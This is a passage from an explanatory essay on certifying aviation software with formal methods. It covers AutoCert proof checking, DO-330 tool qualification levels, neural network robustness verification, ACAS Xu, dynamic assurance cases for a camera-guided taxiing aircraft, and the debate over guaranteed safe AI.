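Basir used a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, to analyse how the verification could go wrong. She then checked whether her safety cases dealt with each cause. Her checklist marks an unreliable theorem prover as covered, but the strategy it cites is to prove the verification conditions with an automated theorem prover. This is circular unless someone has separately established that the prover is reliable. The checklist cites the same strategy against incorrectly generated conditions, but proving a condition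 cannot show that it was the right one to prove.

In their later paper, Basir and colleagues still deferred the soundness of the logic to the second safety case, and included the correctness of the prover only as a justification node. They say that users of their method no longer have to trust an arbitrary program, but do have to trust the certifier. This can be worthwhile if many programs go through the same certifier, since people need to examine it only once, but a single fault in it could then affect all those programs.

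### What DO-330 would require

A developer seeking certification would instead handle the tool under DO-330. Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, explains that a tool needs qualification when it replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on how critical the aircraft software is and on what could happen if the tool went wrong.

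For Level A software, a code generator needs TQL-1, the most demanding level, because it could put an error into the aircraft. A tool that only checks software could at worst miss an error, so it needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other work. Lawford gives the example of a developer who proves that code meets its low-level requirements and therefore skips unit tests.

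TQL-5 has 14 objectives, and TQL-4 adds 24 more. AutoCert would probably have to meet 14 objectives if its proofs only supplemented the usual tests of Level A software, and 38 if they replaced some of those tests. This difference matters to anyone who hopes that proofs will make enough tests unnecessary to justify the work of producing them.

The scheme also helps explain the appeal of checking generated code with a tool like AutoCert. Basir and colleagues say that developers rarely qualify code generators because it is expensive and they would have to do it again for every project and tool version. A verifier that checks the generator's output can qualify at a lower level. Lawford is fairly optimistic about this, and one of his aims is to show academic developers that qualifying a formal tool may not be very hard.

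He classifies the Tabular Expression Toolbox, which engineers use to write requirements as tables. He assigns it TQL-5 when it is used to check that a table covers every possible input and never gives two conflicting answers, and TQL-1 when it is used to generate code from the tables.

The toolbox sends its checks to two independent provers. Lawford thinks that, on a literal reading of DO-330, neither prover needs qualification because each checks the other's output. The toolbox itself still needs it, since a fault in how it represents the tables could invalidate both provers' results. The same would be true of AutoCert if it required two of its five provers to agree on every condition. A bug in one prover would matter much less, but both would receive their formulas from the same generator.

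At TQL-5, the developer must define how people will use the tool and what it should produce, install it properly, track its configuration, and run verification cases to show that it works as specified. AutoCert could meet all 14 TQL-5 objectives and still accept a reversed heading, unless the verification cases included one.

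## How far does this reasoning carry to complex and learned systems?

AutoCert only works if an engineer can write down what the code's result should be and the intermediate steps have meanings. The autopilot code meets both conditions, so AutoCert can match line 542 to a statement about roll error and work backwards. A neural network often meets neither. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training algorithm adjusts until the network reproduces a set of examples well enough, and none of its neurons has to correspond to a quantity such as roll error.

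In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) divides assurance into four claims: the requirements capture what the customer wants, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. DO-178C concerns only the last two. But a learned component may have no written specification for those claims to refer to. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report that Pai co-wrote, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) say that the training data in effect take its place, because each example is an instance of the required behaviour. If the examples include no wet runways, the developer has not specified what the network should do on a wet runway.

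### What a robustness proof covers

For image classifiers, researchers commonly try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε, the property is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Distance here usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. The leading tools calculate bounds on the network's outputs over the whole neighbourhood of x. If the original class scores above all the others everywhere within those bounds, the tool has proved the property. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

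In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for a seven-layer convolutional network that Kaulen had trained with a method meant to make verification easier. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ε was 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale. It classified 83.54 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04 per cent and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 658. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60.28 per cent of the images and ran out of time on 1,433.

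*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons, because the general problem is NP-complete (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently). That limit seems too pessimistic for robustness. Convolutional networks for images usually have far more neurons, and NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases.

Denney and Pai's question about fit is harder to answer here than it was for the autopilot. A network that labels every picture "runway" is perfectly robust but useless. Counting only correctly classified images, as Ladner and colleagues do, removes this problem, but the proofs still cover only the neighbourhoods of particular test images, and a camera on an aircraft will produce new images. Fog or blur can also change an image by much more than two brightness steps, although Agogino and colleagues describe a tool, DeepCert, that checks robustness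 to haze, blur and contrast directly.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest asking whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

Suppose a reviewer thinks that a good robustness score has a 60 per cent chance of turning up if the network copes with fog, and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. The measure is then 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the score says little about fog. For a claim about slight sensor noise, the two chances might be 90 and 10 per cent, which gives 0.8. (Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements to numbers like these.)

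The competition also provides evidence about whether verifiers can be trusted, which AutoCert's users never had. Of the 13 tools in its main track, eight returned answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a required counterexample. An early prototype had 955 of these, the tool in fourth place had 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The true figures could be higher, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance and may miss a false proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, as AutoCert's proofs do, although the networks run with rounding.

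A verifier could instead produce a proof for a separate program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten such proofs, using a version of the verifier Marabou that generates them. This version works on only some of the competition's benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs from all entrants.

### Aircraft positions and pictures

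Properties are much easier to write down for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its very large table of advice into 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for possible advice, such as turning left.

Experts could write ten properties for these networks because the inputs are physical quantities. In an example from Agogino and colleagues, the network should advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is more than about 56,000 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. A pilot can judge whether this is sensible without knowing anything about neural networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

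In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use the advice table itself as the specification for simplified versions of the system. They run a small network on every point of the table's grid and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. The combined system checks this store first and uses the network only if the store has no entry. The best networks matched at least 97 per cent of the table, and the combined system matched all of it. The horizontal version takes up almost a thousand times less space than the table, so it should fit on current avionics hardware.

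This is a strong result for a narrow task. It does not cover positions between the grid points, though an earlier form of the method covered continuous regions under more restricted conditions. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table gives good advice, just as AutoCert's proofs did not show that their axioms were correct. Christensen and colleagues also cite an earlier certification argument for such a system, drawn in GSN, that links formal verification results to the objectives of a planned aviation standard. This is close to what Denney and Pai had in mind.

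Image recognition rarely allows any of this. Agogino and colleagues give the example of a network that should recognise every image of the digit 9. The desired output is easy to state, but nobody can define "all images of the digit 9" in terms of pixel values.

Their partial solution is a tool called Prophecy, which looks for patterns of neuron activity shared by many images of a 9. A solver can then try to prove that the network outputs "9" whenever such a pattern occurs. A successful proof establishes a theorem about the network, but a badly drawn 4 might produce the same pattern, so someone still needs evidence about which images produce it.

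Prophecy seems more useful for ACAS Xu, where it divided computationally demanding proofs into parts that solvers could handle separately. An argument pattern could record this division much as Denney and Pai's patterns record AutoCert's division of proofs.

### Measuring confidence on the runway

Denney and Pai's work on learned components has relied mainly on probabilities. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai studied an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the direction it is pointing, which a conventional controller uses to steer.

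They wanted assurance that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. This is a property of the whole system, and an accurate network doesn't guarantee it, because the controller could still steer badly. Instead of trying to prove the property, they calculate an "assurance measure":

Pr(|true distance from the centreline| < 2 m).

The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which tracks uncertain quantities over time. It combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates and the aircraft's previous position, and forecasts about two seconds ahead. In one simulated scenario, it gave roughly 95 per cent confidence that the aircraft was within the limit. If the estimated chance of being outside the limit is 30 per cent or more, the claim no longer holds, and the system can command the aircraft to slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose this threshold with their industrial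 partners to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often.

They compared the model with the system's own estimates in a flight simulator, under conditions that were not used to develop either. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, a network trained only in clear weather detected 1 per cent of the occasions when the aircraft was outside the limit. The model detected 99 per cent, but raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the occasions when the aircraft was inside it. In clear weather at 11:45, the network detected 20 per cent of violations and the model 80 per cent. With a differently trained network, the model made no errors in any of three test conditions.

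These results suggest that the measure can detect failures that the network misses. But the model missed a fifth of the violations in one clear-weather test, and all the data came from a simulator. Asaadi and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic" and leave the reliability of the model's software to future work.

### Updating a safety case in service

A proof about the Swift's autopilot remains valid as long as the code stays the same and the assumptions hold, but evidence about a learned component can lose its relevance when the weather or the airport changes. Denney and Pai therefore want operators to keep checking a safety case after approval, an idea they first published with Ibrahim Habli in 2015.

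Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, distinguish updates during a mission from updates between missions. During a mission, AdvoCATE can attach conditions to the solution nodes of an argument, such as a monitor having received a signal in each of the last three time steps. It colours the nodes green, orange or red, and rules determine how the colours spread upwards to the claims. Changes to the reasoning belong between missions, when people can review them.

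In 2024, Denney and Pai added a way to calculate how risk changes between missions. They returned to the taxiing aircraft, which should disengage its learned perception when the centreline markings are obscured. In their illustrative example, this failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so the estimated probability that it works is 24/32 = 0.75. In service, it fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Bayesian updating adds the new results to the old ones:

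(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.71.

They also raise the estimated probability that the markings are obscured, and feed both numbers into a model of how the aircraft could run off the side of the runway. The probability of this happening rises from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 1.49. The official risk category stays at "low", so an operator looking only at the category would miss the increase. If the operator also allows later emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and breaches the safety target, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

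Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift". Their example shows why it is worth measuring, but the arithmetic seems flawed. They count the six other taxi operations as successful disengagements, yet they assume that the markings were obscured only four times. If the aircraft needed to disengage only those four times and failed each time, the estimate should fall to 24/36, or about 0.67.

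Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt numerical estimates for very rare events, and think that ratios may be easier to defend than absolute probabilities. In the 2023 slides, they and Menzies say the goal is "insight, not numbers". In 2025, Pai took up the related problem of deriving performance targets for a learned component from the safety objectives of the surrounding aircraft system.

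### Where proof still helps

Formal proof is still useful for these systems, but what is worth proving changes. Asaadi and colleagues point out that their probability model is simple enough for formal verification. A proof could show, for instance, that the software always declares the claim unsatisfied when the calculated risk reaches 30 per cent, but not that the calculated risk is correct.

Agogino and colleagues describe two ways to verify the system around a network. In the first, analysts measure how often the network makes each kind of error and put those frequencies into a simplified model of the aircraft. A model checker then calculates the probability of an unsafe outcome. The calculation may be exact, but the error frequencies come from data and might not apply at another airport.

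The second method leaves the network out of the analysis. A tool works out the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that would guarantee the system's safety, and a runtime monitor checks that assumption during operation. This fits well with an evidence argument, where one branch would contain the proof that the system is safe if the assumption holds, and another would explain what the monitor does when the assumption fails. The second branch needs as much attention as the first, since a monitor is not much use without a safe response, such as braking or handing over to a simpler controller.

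### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have issued initial guidance on learned components. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA wants limits on how much a network's performance may drop on new data, verification against requirements, and evidence that the network behaves stably in all intended conditions. They conclude that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives. Formal methods could therefore have a role, but this conclusion does not settle how much credit a developer would get for a robustness proof.

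ED-324 / ARP6983, the standard that should give more detail, was still in development when Kirov described the field in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* in 2026. Agogino and colleagues, who wrote their recommendations partly to inform the FAA, list formal verification as relevant evidence, alongside tests, data checks and runtime monitoring. They do not say how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

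Christensen and colleagues report that people have so far shown that some learned components can meet conventional standards up to level C, the third most critical. The FAA is also exploring level A, the most critical. In July 2026 it published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report that uses explicit arguments from stated premises to assess a learned system for lining an aircraft up with a runway. The report suggests that structured arguments may be useful where existing objectives do not fit, though it is not a rule.

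### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal to apply formal guarantees to AI systems in general. They combine a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

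Andrew Dickson objected that neither the world model nor the specification can be made good enough for the threats that matter most. A proof concerns symbols, and someone has to show that those symbols match the world. For a system that interacts with people, showing this might require a model of human biology or behaviour far more detailed than any that exists, plus measurements that nobody can take.

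Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a perfect model. The model can be deliberately cautious and allow for many possible outcomes, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. AI systems could also help write the models and specifications for people to review. These are reasonable answers, but even a cautious model has to include the outcomes that matter, because a limit calculated from it does not cover any way of causing harm that it leaves out.

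The aviation examples partly support each side. Collision avoidance has something like all three components: a model of how aircraft move, a table of advice, and a check of the network against the table. A model for taxiing by camera would have to include every shadow, puddle and faded marking that could affect the image. Dickson's objection therefore seems weak for some narrow tasks and strong for general-purpose systems, whose surroundings are much harder to describe than a runway.

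AI may make the verifier's part much less work. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had an AI model write the code. It scored 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. AI can also write proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI if a proof checker checks them.

If AI could produce proofs quickly, much of the difficulty would shift from proving to specifying. From the Swift's heading axioms, an AI could prove code correct even if the code chose the reverse heading. But Rushby recommends challenging a specification with trial theorems, and quick proofs would let an engineer try hundreds instead of a few. This would help less with the digit 9, which has no adequate definition to test.

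Denney and Pai do not discuss guaranteed safe AI in their 2024 paper, so any comparison is an inference from their methods. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, they want explicit models and assumptions. But they treat the probabilities in their model as provisional and expect operators to correct them with data from service. Such a model is easier to build than a world model that is adequate from the start, but some of its errors will be found only after deployment. In their taxiing example, leaving the runway has the second-lowest of five severity grades, which leaves some room to learn this way, but there is much less room when the first failure could be catastrophic.
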